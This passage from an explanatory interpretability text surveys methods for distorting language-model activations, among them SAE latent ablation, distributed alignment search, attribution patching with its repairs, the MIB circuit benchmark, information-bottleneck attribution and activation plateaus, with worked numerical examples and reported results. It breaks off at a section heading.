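Erasure requires labels for the property. An SAE supplies candidate directions without them. It rewrites a state as

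h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of the SAE's i-th unit or latent, fᵢ is how active that latent is on this input, and e is the error, the part of the state the SAE fails to reconstruct. To ablate latent k, the researcher subtracts its term and keeps everything else: h′ = h − f_k d_k.

Ablating a latent should leave e in place, because removing e also distorts the state. Suppose h = (5, 3) and the SAE reconstructs it as 4·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (4, 2), so e = (1, 1). Ablating the first latent should give (1, 3). If the researcher instead sets f₁ to zero and passes only the reconstruction to the next layer, the state becomes (0, 2), and the measured effect includes the loss of e.

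Subtracting a latent's term can also be more precise than removing its whole direction. In the example with overlapping features, the state was 2r + s. If an SAE assigned the strengths correctly, subtracting the term for r would remove 2r and leave s = (1, 0) intact, whereas directional ablation shortened and turned s. This advantage depends on the SAE finding the right directions and strengths, and on the researcher choosing the right latents.

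Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, show how a choice of latents that looks right can fail. To find latents that detect ungrammatical sentences, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. They chose the latents that were most active on the ungrammatical sentences relative to the grammatical ones. If these latents detect violations, switching them off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable. In several of the six models, it did so for most phenomena, and by more than switching off an equal number of random latents.

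But ablating a violation detector should also have little effect on grammatical sentences. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, while ablating random latents changed each by about −0.02. The chosen latents therefore affected the probability of sentences in general. Hardy and Padó required three results: a rise for ungrammatical sentences, stability for grammatical ones, and a larger effect on the ungrammatical. Only one phenomenon met all three with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2. The comparison runs also left out the SAE's error, so that omission doesn't explain the difference between chosen and random latents. Hardy and Padó acknowledge that the selection rule or the SAEs could be at fault, so the results don't prove that the models lack violation detectors.

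### Swapping a learned subspace

An ablation shows that something in the subspace matters, but not which property it encodes. An interchange intervention tests this by giving the feature a different value and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. It is activation patching restricted to a subspace. With h the state on the original input and h_s the state on a second, source input, the new state is

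h′ = h + UUᵀ(h_s − h)

In the two-neuron example, if U contains only r and the source state is 5r − 3q = (0.6, 5.8), the new state is 5r + q = (3.8, 3.4), which has the source's value for A and the original value for B.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns U. Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm, for example that the network first works out whether two objects are the same and then uses that result to answer. For each pair of inputs the hypothesis predicts an answer y*, the one the network should give if "same or different" took its value from the source. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts U by gradient descent to minimise

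L(U) = −E[log p(y* | x, h ← h′)]

where p is the probability the network gives to y* on input x after the swap. In practice DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps the first k coordinates. The researcher has to choose k by trial, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it too. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the network gives y*.

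Geiger and colleagues reached perfect scores on two small tasks, judging equality and judging whether one word's meaning entails another's. The subspace learned for entailment broke down into parts that encoded the identity of the words, but the one learned for equality did not. The perfect score on entailment therefore did not show whether the subspace stored the judgement itself or the information used to make it.

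The score also needs a baseline. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports swaps in GPT-2 small on the two-name sentences, at attention heads that earlier work had identified. For the variable that encodes the position of the repeated name, the accuracies were:

- 79.0% with a DAS subspace;
- 77.2% with the heads' whole output;
- 40.5% with a random subspace;
- 33.3% with no swap at all.

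DAS clearly beat the random subspace but did only slightly better than swapping everything, so on this measure the gain from isolating a subspace is small. For a second variable, which name is repeated, doing nothing scored 100% because changing that name doesn't change the right answer, so accuracy there can't measure the quality of the subspace. DAS can also find a subspace that controls the answer even though the network doesn't normally use it, a failure called the subspace patching illusion.

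### Separating the intended effect from side effects

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity while leaving the others unchanged. It covers five kinds of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. Suppose a method identifies a subspace in Llama2-7B as encoding a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces its values in that subspace with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". With the same replacement, the answer to "People in Paris speak" should remain "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute whose answers change as intended, and the Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes whose answers stay the same. The overall score is the average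 of the two.

A method that does nothing scores about 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, and one that swaps the whole state scores roughly the reverse, so both have an overall score of around 0.5, the natural baseline. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 for one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. The SAE did better than either trivial method, but about three in ten swaps missed their target and about a quarter of the other answers changed.

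Huang and colleagues compared SAEs, linear probes, principal components, sets of individual neurons and DAS, and a multi-task version of DAS did best. Its training data contain pairs on which the target attribute should change and pairs on which other attributes should not, so it is trained directly on what the benchmark measures. Huang and colleagues tested on cities or prompts held out from training, which rules out memorisation but does not remove this advantage over methods like SAEs that are not trained for the task. A low Isolation score can also be due to the network rather than the method. If the network computes the continent from the country, no intervention on a subspace will change the country without also changing the continent.

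### Controls for a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's internal states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A single direction therefore doesn't capture the whole curve, although a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of its variance. The team then zeroed the leading dimensions of the count subspace at one early layer and, as a control, zeroed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Prediction became much worse only when they removed the count subspace and the next token was a line break.

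They then changed the count instead of deleting it. One prompt had 42 characters on its current line, followed by a word that might or might not fit. At the last two tokens and in three early layers, they subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The ablation had shown that the subspace matters for line breaks, and this result is stronger because the effect depended on which count they substituted.

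The comparison with ordinary tokens is more informative here than the comparison with a random subspace. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace of k dimensions contains on average only k/d of a vector's squared length, so removing one barely changes the state when k is small. Removing the feature's subspace must have a larger effect than this, but so would removing almost any directions in which the states vary a lot. When Gurnee and colleagues removed their subspace, predictions other than line breaks hardly suffered, which suggests that it was not just a set of general-purpose directions.

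*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared removing language subspaces with a tougher control than removing random dimensions, which was to remove the dimensions along which the states vary most. The study used maths problems in eleven languages to estimate subspaces for language identity in four models, once from the differences between the languages' average states and once from the differences between translations of the same problem. The researchers removed each subspace and tested a language probe trained on the original states. Removing the ten-dimensional subspace of averages lowered the probe's accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, while removing ten random dimensions left it at 100%. Removing the ten dimensions of greatest variance, chosen without using language labels, did about as much damage as removing the language subspace. In Qwen3-8B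 it did more, lowering accuracy to 19% compared with 24%. The comparison with random dimensions is therefore not enough to show that the subspaces are specific to language.

A probe trained before the removal only tests for the feature where it was originally encoded. When Punglia and colleagues trained fresh linear probes on the altered states, the probes still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy in every setting, including removals of up to 100 dimensions. Guessing would give about 9%.

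This is consistent with the theorem about class averages. Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspaces to one set of problems and trained the probes on another. Ten dimensions are enough to remove every difference between eleven averages, so the first estimate should make linear probes fail on the problems used to fit it. On new problems the averages differ slightly, and a probe needs only a small, consistent difference. An erasure fitted to one dataset therefore needs checking with a fresh probe on another.

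Removing language information from the middle layers is meant to stop it interfering with reasoning the model shares across languages. Punglia and colleagues also checked which language the model answered in. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit that raised accuracy most took it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones, without changing any activations, raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points across nine other languages, and almost all the answers were then in the wrong language. The gain from the edit may likewise come from pushing the model towards a language in which it does maths better. An edit to a single dimension raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language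 by 1.6 points, though Punglia and colleagues selected that edit on the same problems they used to test it.

A comparison with an unrelated task, such as Li and Subramani's specificity gap, serves the same purpose as the check on ordinary tokens. The model must perform the unrelated task well without the distortion, and the researcher should choose the task before seeing the results.

### Different directions for the same topic

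Even a distortion that passes these tests may not identify the direction the network uses. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared several methods in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) by adding a feature instead of removing it. They picked ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, and pushed the internal states of four models towards each topic while the models continued 210 open-ended prompts. They counted a push as successful if the topic appeared in the text, and measured the size of the push as the length of the change divided by the length of the original state. Another language model rated the coherence of the output.

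The most successful methods were the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens takes the matrix that normally turns a model's final state into token scores and applies it to an intermediate state. The tuned lens adds a learned adjustment. Bhalla and colleagues used both in reverse, to find a change to the state that would raise the score for a token such as "coffee". The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, with the output still close to its normal coherence. SAEs, probes and steering vectors (differences between average states with and without the topic) needed larger changes and did more harm to the text. This was true of the probes even though they classified the topics with 100% accuracy. Some SAE latents had misleading labels. For example, a latent labelled "coffee" also responded to beans. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better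 combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

This test suits the lenses because they start from the output token and the test counts whether that token appears. A direction that raises the score for "coffee" may not be the one the model uses when it reads about coffee. In support of this caution, SAE directions were nearly perpendicular to lens directions for the same topic, even where both kinds of push succeeded.

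## How is the search carried out over thousands of candidates?

The direct way to find which parts of a network matter is to distort each one in turn, but every test needs its own run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. There are far more neurons to test. Counting each neuron once per position, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of runs again.

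Researchers avoid most of these runs either by estimating all the effects from gradients or by learning a mask that sets how strongly to distort each part.

### Estimating every effect at once

The gradient of the output measure M is a list of slopes, one for each activation, giving how fast M changes as that activation changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces all of these slopes in one backward pass through the network. Attribution patching multiplies each slope by the size of the proposed change:

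M(h′) − M(h) ≈ (h′ − h)·∇M(h)

Here M(h) is the output measure when the state at the cut is h. The left side is the effect defined earlier with its sign reversed, so a negative value means the original activation was raising M. In the three-number example, the score was 2a + 0b − c, so the slopes are 2, 0 and −1. For the state (2, 3, 1), the estimated changes from zeroing each entry are −4, 0 and 1. These estimates are exact because the score is a weighted sum.

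Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that the method needs one forward pass for each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. Testing the heads of GPT-2 XL one by one would take about 30,000 times as much. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would test whole layers first and split up only the important ones.

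The estimate assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly, which is more plausible for small changes than for large ones. Nanda found that, on the two-name sentences in GPT-2 small, the estimate agreed well with real patching for the outputs of heads and most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. He recommends it for listing candidates to test with real patching. A false positive does little harm because that test exposes it, but a false negative is worse because the researcher never tests that part.

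### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives. The first is saturation, where an activation feeds into a function that is flat at the activation's current value. An attention head scores a query vector from one position against a key vector from each position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows the S-shaped curve σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s measures how far its score exceeds the others.

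Suppose s is 6 on the normal prompt and −2 on the counterfactual. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at s = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.020. By this estimate, a head that almost stops attending to the right word would seem barely changed.

The other cause is that a component's direct and indirect effects can partly cancel. The direct effect reaches the output through the residual stream, and the indirect effect comes from changing what later layers do. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −4.95, reduces the estimated total to 0.05, a tenth of its true size.

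### Repairing the estimate

AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' method, fixes each problem separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

For cancellation it uses GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

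estimate = (|I₁| + |I₂| + … + |I_L|) / (L − 1)

I_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ blocked, and L is the number of layers. Suppose the component above is in the first of ten layers and its indirect effect passes through a single later layer. The estimate is 0 when its own layer is blocked, 5 when the later layer is blocked, and 0.05 in the other eight cases. The sum is 5.4, and dividing by 9 gives 0.6. This is close to the true 0.5 partly by luck, but the component no longer looks negligible. The method requires one more backward pass per layer.

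Integrated gradients takes a more general approach. Instead of using the slope at the starting point, it averages the slopes along the straight line from h to h′:

M(h′) − M(h) = ∫₀¹ (h′ − h)·∇M(h + t(h′ − h)) dt

This is exact if the average covers the whole line, but in practice researchers use a few points along it. Another fix keeps the starting point but adds a term for curvature, meaning how fast the slope is changing there. The table shows each method applied to the saturated attention weight.

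| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Exact | −0.878 |
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.020 |
| Gradient plus curvature | −0.098 |
| Integrated gradients, five evenly spaced points | −0.887 |
| Recomputing the softmax, as in AtP\* | −0.878 |

The curvature term helps little because the curve is still nearly flat at s = 6.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the runs needed to confirm the largest effects when testing components from the largest estimated effect to the smallest. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives, which included distorting random subsets or fixed blocks of components, and AtP\* needed fewer still. On a prompt about which country a city is in, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax.

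The evidence that GradDrop works by undoing cancellation is weaker. GradDrop recovered three neurons with large effects that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as you would expect if the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so it needs a different explanation. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, and Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain estimate for neurons when averaging over many prompts.

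Even with repairs, the search can miss important components. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest distorting random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low. If the average effect is about the same whether or not a subset includes a given component, that component's own effect is probably small, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on its size.

### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues checked only whether the ranking was right. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. They report the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a curvature correction, applied in either one step or five steps along the line from h to h′. All figures in the table are percentages, and a dash marks a method they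 judged too slow for the model.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

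The repairs usually remove most of the error on the two-name sentences, but they hardly help on factual recall, where even the best repair left an error of between 32% and 64% in the five models tested. Zhang and Wang used a cruder distortion there, replacing one token with a random one instead of swapping names. In theory, the error of integrated gradients shrinks towards zero as the number of steps increases, but in Pythia-410M it was still 18.8% with about 40 steps, so much of the remaining error probably has some other source.

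Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, although its true effect ranked 7th. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, and that earlier repairs are incomplete because they account only for the component itself. As evidence, they report that a correction based on a neuron's own activation function made the error far worse. But AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating its curvature, and they left it out of their main comparison, so it is unclear how well it would have done.

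A more serious objection to their correction is the amount of compute it takes. Correcting the estimate for one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas distorting that head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Integrated gradients has the same drawback if run separately for each head. A correction saves time only if many components share the same passes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes distorting a few components directly, using the results to learn how the gradient estimate goes wrong, and correcting the estimates for the other components accordingly.

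### Results on a shared benchmark

Getting each effect right is only a means to finding a good circuit, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on that. A method first scores every edge, or connection between two components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, ablates everything else with counterfactual activations, and calculates how much of the model's behaviour survives:

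f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a logit difference, and "nothing" means every component is ablated. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges. The score is the average distance of f from 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) opened the benchmark to outside teams, and the table shows some of the scores they reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. It also shows two of Mueller and colleagues' own baselines, exact patching and the learned mask. "Questions" are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and "science" is the harder set of school science questions.

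| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, questions | Llama-3.1, questions | Llama-3.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
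| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Edges with a stable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

The first form of integrated gradients moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in five steps and computes the gradients at every edge, so all the edges share the same few passes. The second moves the activations instead, one layer at a time, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. The ensemble averages the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. The last method recalculates the scores on resampled data and drops edges whose estimated effect keeps changing sign. It also makes other changes to how edges are picked.

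Integrated gradients does much better than plain attribution patching for Qwen on the two-name sentences, but on Llama's science questions plain attribution patching does better than either form of integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues judged integrated gradients over inputs the best method overall in their comparison. The outside entries were better by a few hundredths on some tasks, but the stable-sign method did much worse on Llama's colour questions.

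Exact patching did badly on Qwen, even though it measures each edge's effect instead of estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also suggest that the effect of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together, for instance when one component can stand in for another. They also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit, measuring how often a true edge outranked a false one, where guessing scores about 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.73, integrated gradients over activations 0.81, and exact patching only 0.28. Using too few examples would push the score towards 0.5, not below it, so something else must explain the 0.28.

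The choice of ablation matters here too. On the two-name sentences in GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 when estimating the effect of counterfactual replacement, 0.29 when estimating that of mean ablation and 0.30 for optimal ablation. The benchmark uses counterfactual replacement, so this comparison favours methods that do the same.

A method can also get a low score even when its small circuits are poor, because the score averages over all circuit sizes. If its circuits failed completely with less than 1% of the edges and worked perfectly with more, it would still score about 0.01.

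### Learning how much noise each activation can take

Gradients estimate the effect of each distortion separately. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) instead distort a whole layer at once and learn how much noise they can add to each activation while the network still gives the right answer. They designed this method, called the Information Bottleneck for Attribution (IBA), for image classifiers. A layer of such a network has a grid of positions, with one activation per channel at each position. Each channel detects a different pattern.

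The method replaces each activation R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as that activation has over many images. The mask value λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, and at λ = 0 it is pure noise. To choose λ for every activation, Schulz and colleagues minimise

L = L_CE + β·L_I

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. The second measures how much information the activations still carry, and β sets how heavily to penalise it. Activations the network doesn't need for the right answer therefore become noisy, while the rest stay clean.

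The ideal information term would be the mutual information between R and Z, which is how much knowing Z tells you about R. It is the average KL divergence between P(Z|R), the distribution of Z for a given R, and P(Z), its distribution over all images. Nobody can compute P(Z) exactly for a real network, so Schulz and colleagues replace it with Q(Z), a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the noise, treating the activations as independent. This gives

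L_I = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] = I(R; Z) + KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

A KL divergence is never negative, so L_I is at least as large as the true mutual information. If Q is a poor match for P, the method overstates the information.

Take one activation with R = 2, noise of mean 0 and variance 1, and λ = 0.5. Then Z has mean 0.5 × 2 = 1 and variance 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. The divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, which gives

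KL = ½(0.25 + 1² − 1 − ln 0.25) ≈ 0.82 nats

or 1.18 bits, since a bit is about 0.69 nats. With λ = 0 the divergence is 0, and as λ approaches 1 it grows without limit.

To explain one image, Schulz and colleagues take these steps:

1. They write λ as σ(α), using the S-shaped curve from before so that it stays between 0 and 1, and start every α at 5. This makes λ about 0.993, so the layer is almost undisturbed.
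2. They make ten copies of the image, add different noise to each, and adjust α by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights alone. They do this ten times, blurring the mask slightly so that neighbouring positions get similar values.
3. They calculate the divergence for each activation, add up the channels at each position, and stretch the result to the size of the image. The map is then in bits.

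A second version, the readout bottleneck, trains another network on the whole training set to predict the mask. It needs no optimisation for a new image, but it did worse in most of the tests.

### How the noise maps performed in 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two image classifiers already in common use. The baselines included occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. The degradation test replaces tiles of the image with a constant, starting with the map's highest-ranked tiles in one run and its lowest-ranked tiles in another. The score is the area between the two curves of the network's confidence. The bounding-box test measures what share of the map's n highest pixels fall inside a box of n pixels that a person has drawn around the object. Each table cell gives IBA's best score, followed by the best score of any baseline.

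| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation, 8×8 tiles | 0.573 / 0.565 | 0.582 / 0.555 |
| Degradation, 14×14 tiles | 0.573 / 0.577 | 0.585 / 0.576 |
| Bounding box | 0.620 / 0.468 | 0.593 / 0.441 |

IBA was best in five of the six settings, but its lead in the degradation tests was small. Schulz and colleagues had also tuned its hyperparameters on that test, while running the baselines with their usual ones. IBA's lead on bounding boxes was much larger, but that test measures how well maps agree with people about where the object is. Schulz and colleagues point out that a network might recognise a locomotive by the tracks, in which case an accurate map would score badly.

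The maps passed a basic check that some older methods failed. When Schulz and colleagues randomised the network's last layer, the maps changed considerably. Maps from two of the baselines, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed similar even with much of the network randomised.

Fitting the mask to one image at a time also raised ResNet-50's accuracy, from 76% without noise to 98% with noise at the recommended β. The optimisation uses the right label, so it can find noise that hides evidence for the wrong classes. For an image that the network normally gets wrong, the map therefore shows which activations can support the right answer, not why the network gave the wrong one.

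### What a score of zero guarantees

Because L_I never understates the information, a score of zero means that no information from that region gets through the bottleneck. If the network still gives the right answer, it does not need that region. Schulz and colleagues note that the network might still use the region when there is no noise. They acknowledge that the method can discard evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class. For example, if a picture contains two dogs and either would be enough for the answer "dog", the optimisation can let less information through by hiding one of them. The hidden dog then scores zero, although the undisturbed network may have used both. Maps of a single object can also vary slightly between runs, because the noise is random.

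The guarantee applies to activations at a position in the layer. Each activation depends on a patch of the image around that position, so the guarantee doesn't mean you could delete the corresponding pixels. In practice, most unimportant regions also score close to zero rather than exactly zero, so some information may still get through.

### Masks for language models and channels

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the same method to BERT. They scored each token in a text by adding up the information at that token, then removed the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the original class fell. On film reviews, it fell by 0.229 with the bottleneck's scores, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients and 0.038 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered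 inputs. On news articles, the bottleneck did slightly worse than both, with a fall of 0.029 compared with 0.036 for integrated gradients and 0.033 for LIME. The result also depends on where the bottleneck is placed. They put it after layer 9 of 12, one of the three best places when they compared layers on film reviews from the test set.

De Cao and colleagues introduced another learned mask for language models, DiffMask, in 2020. It trains a small network to predict, from the model's internal states, which input tokens can be replaced with a learned vector while keeping the output the same. Because one predictor has to work for many texts, it can't overfit to a single text as easily as a mask fitted to that text alone.

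In 2019, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi avoided the trade-off that β controls by fixing how much of the image a mask may keep and searching for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score. They also applied this to a layer inside the network, with one mask value per channel, to find the channels that best support a class. This selects channels that work well together, which ranking them one at a time does not guarantee.

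Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, the learned mask in the benchmark table, covers the edges of a whole network. Training ablates edges with low mask values more often or more fully, and the objective rewards keeping few edges and staying close to the model's normal output. The method should therefore suit cases where edges matter only in combination. It matched the gradient methods on the two-name sentences, but on Qwen's colour questions it scored 0.20, while plain attribution patching scored 0.07. It also needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it only on the two smallest models.

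## How does the network respond as the distortion grows?

A small change to a language model's internal state often leaves the output almost the same, but once the change passes a certain size, the output changes rapidly. Gradient estimates such as attribution patching instead assume that doubling a distortion doubles its effect. Researchers study how the model responds by choosing a direction, moving the state further along it, and recording the response at each step.

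Adding a vector usually changes a state's length as well as its direction, so many of these experiments rotate the state instead. To rotate a state h by an angle α towards a direction d, the researcher removes the part of d that lies along h, scales the rest to length 1 to get u, and computes

h(α) = cos(α)·h + sin(α)·‖h‖·u

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h = (3, 4) and u = (0.8, −0.6), a rotation of 30° gives about (4.6, 2.0), which still has length 5. The angle then measures the size of the distortion, and u its direction.

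### Activation plateaus

In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early states of GPT-2 small in random directions. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves a state by 68% of its length. They called this flat region around a real state an activation plateau. Artificial states drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

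In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-2 Large. Using pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, they gradually moved the early state at that token from one text's value to the other's. For some pairs, the output changed steadily. For others, it stayed close to the first text's output, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. These plateaus were flatter and the switch was sharper when more layers lay between the distortion and the measurement.

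An example where the state is a single number shows how layers could produce this. Suppose the two texts give states of 1 and −1, and each layer replaces the state h with (3h − h³)/2, which leaves 1 and −1 unchanged. Each layer pulls states near the same endpoint together and pushes states near the boundary at 0 apart. After three layers, the distance between states that start at 1 and 0.6 shrinks from 0.4 to 0.005, while the distance between states that start at 0.2 and −0.2 grows from 0.4 to 1.2.

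In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come mainly from the MLP blocks. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of every MLP block at its average over the whole path, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, so they don't require it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that such regions emerge during training and become better defined with more training and in larger models.

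Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured how fast a later state moves as an earlier one rotates, in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Natural states lay in basins where this speed was low. The path between two natural states usually crossed a barrier where the speed was high, as at the boundary in the one-number example. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones generally shared a single basin. A classifier that used only the height of the barrier separated natural pairs from artificial ones with scores between 0.94 and 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5.

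### Why a network might damp small changes

One explanation comes from superposition, where features overlap and each active feature produces a weak false reading of the others. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with overlapping features has to remove this interference while preserving the real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) draw on that theoretical work in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

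Suppose a later layer ignores any feature whose value is below 0.3. A push along one feature reaches that threshold at a length of 0.3. If the push is divided evenly between two perpendicular features, each receives 1/√2 of its length, so the push must be 0.42 long to reach the threshold. With 100 such features, each receives a tenth, and the push must be 3 long. A random direction resembles the last case, so if the network corrects errors this way, plateaus should be wide in random directions and narrower along features.

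Plateaus alone are weak evidence for this account. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that any model that behaves correctly should have plateaus, even without superposition, because many slightly different inputs should produce the same output. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary, but accepted that it need not involve superposition. A more specific test has to compare distortions in different directions.

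### Sensitive directions and a misleading baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel moved a real internal state either towards another real state or towards an artificial one with matching statistics. The network's output changed sooner when the target was real. They took this as a sign that the network is more sensitive to combinations of a few real features than to random directions.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from a state x to a target t is t − x, so moving along it also removes part of x. If x and t are perpendicular and each has length 1, a step of length 0.5 towards t shrinks the component along x from 1 to 0.65. Whatever the target, the output may change because the network is losing its original state.

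Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other states, t₁ − t₂, which doesn't deliberately subtract x. They tried pairs of real states and pairs of artificial states with the same covariance as real ones. On about two million tokens in GPT-2 small, the gap between the effects of real and artificial pairs almost vanished. Both kinds of direction still affected the output more than isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Heimersheim later edited the original report to say he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

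The same problem affects a related experiment. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved real states in steps of length 0.5 towards four kinds of target and recorded the step at which the output state changed fastest.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real state | 41.1 |
| Random state with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 |
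| SAE latents matched for how often they are active | 49.6 |
| SAE latents also matched for the angles between them | 43.5 |

The angles between latents appear to matter, since matching them brought the result close to that for real states. But every path subtracts the original state, and part of the remaining gap between the two SAE targets came from their different distances from the starting state. In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues started from states built from SAE latents and moved towards random states. The plateaus around these starting states were less pronounced than those around real states, even when the angles were matched.

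### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

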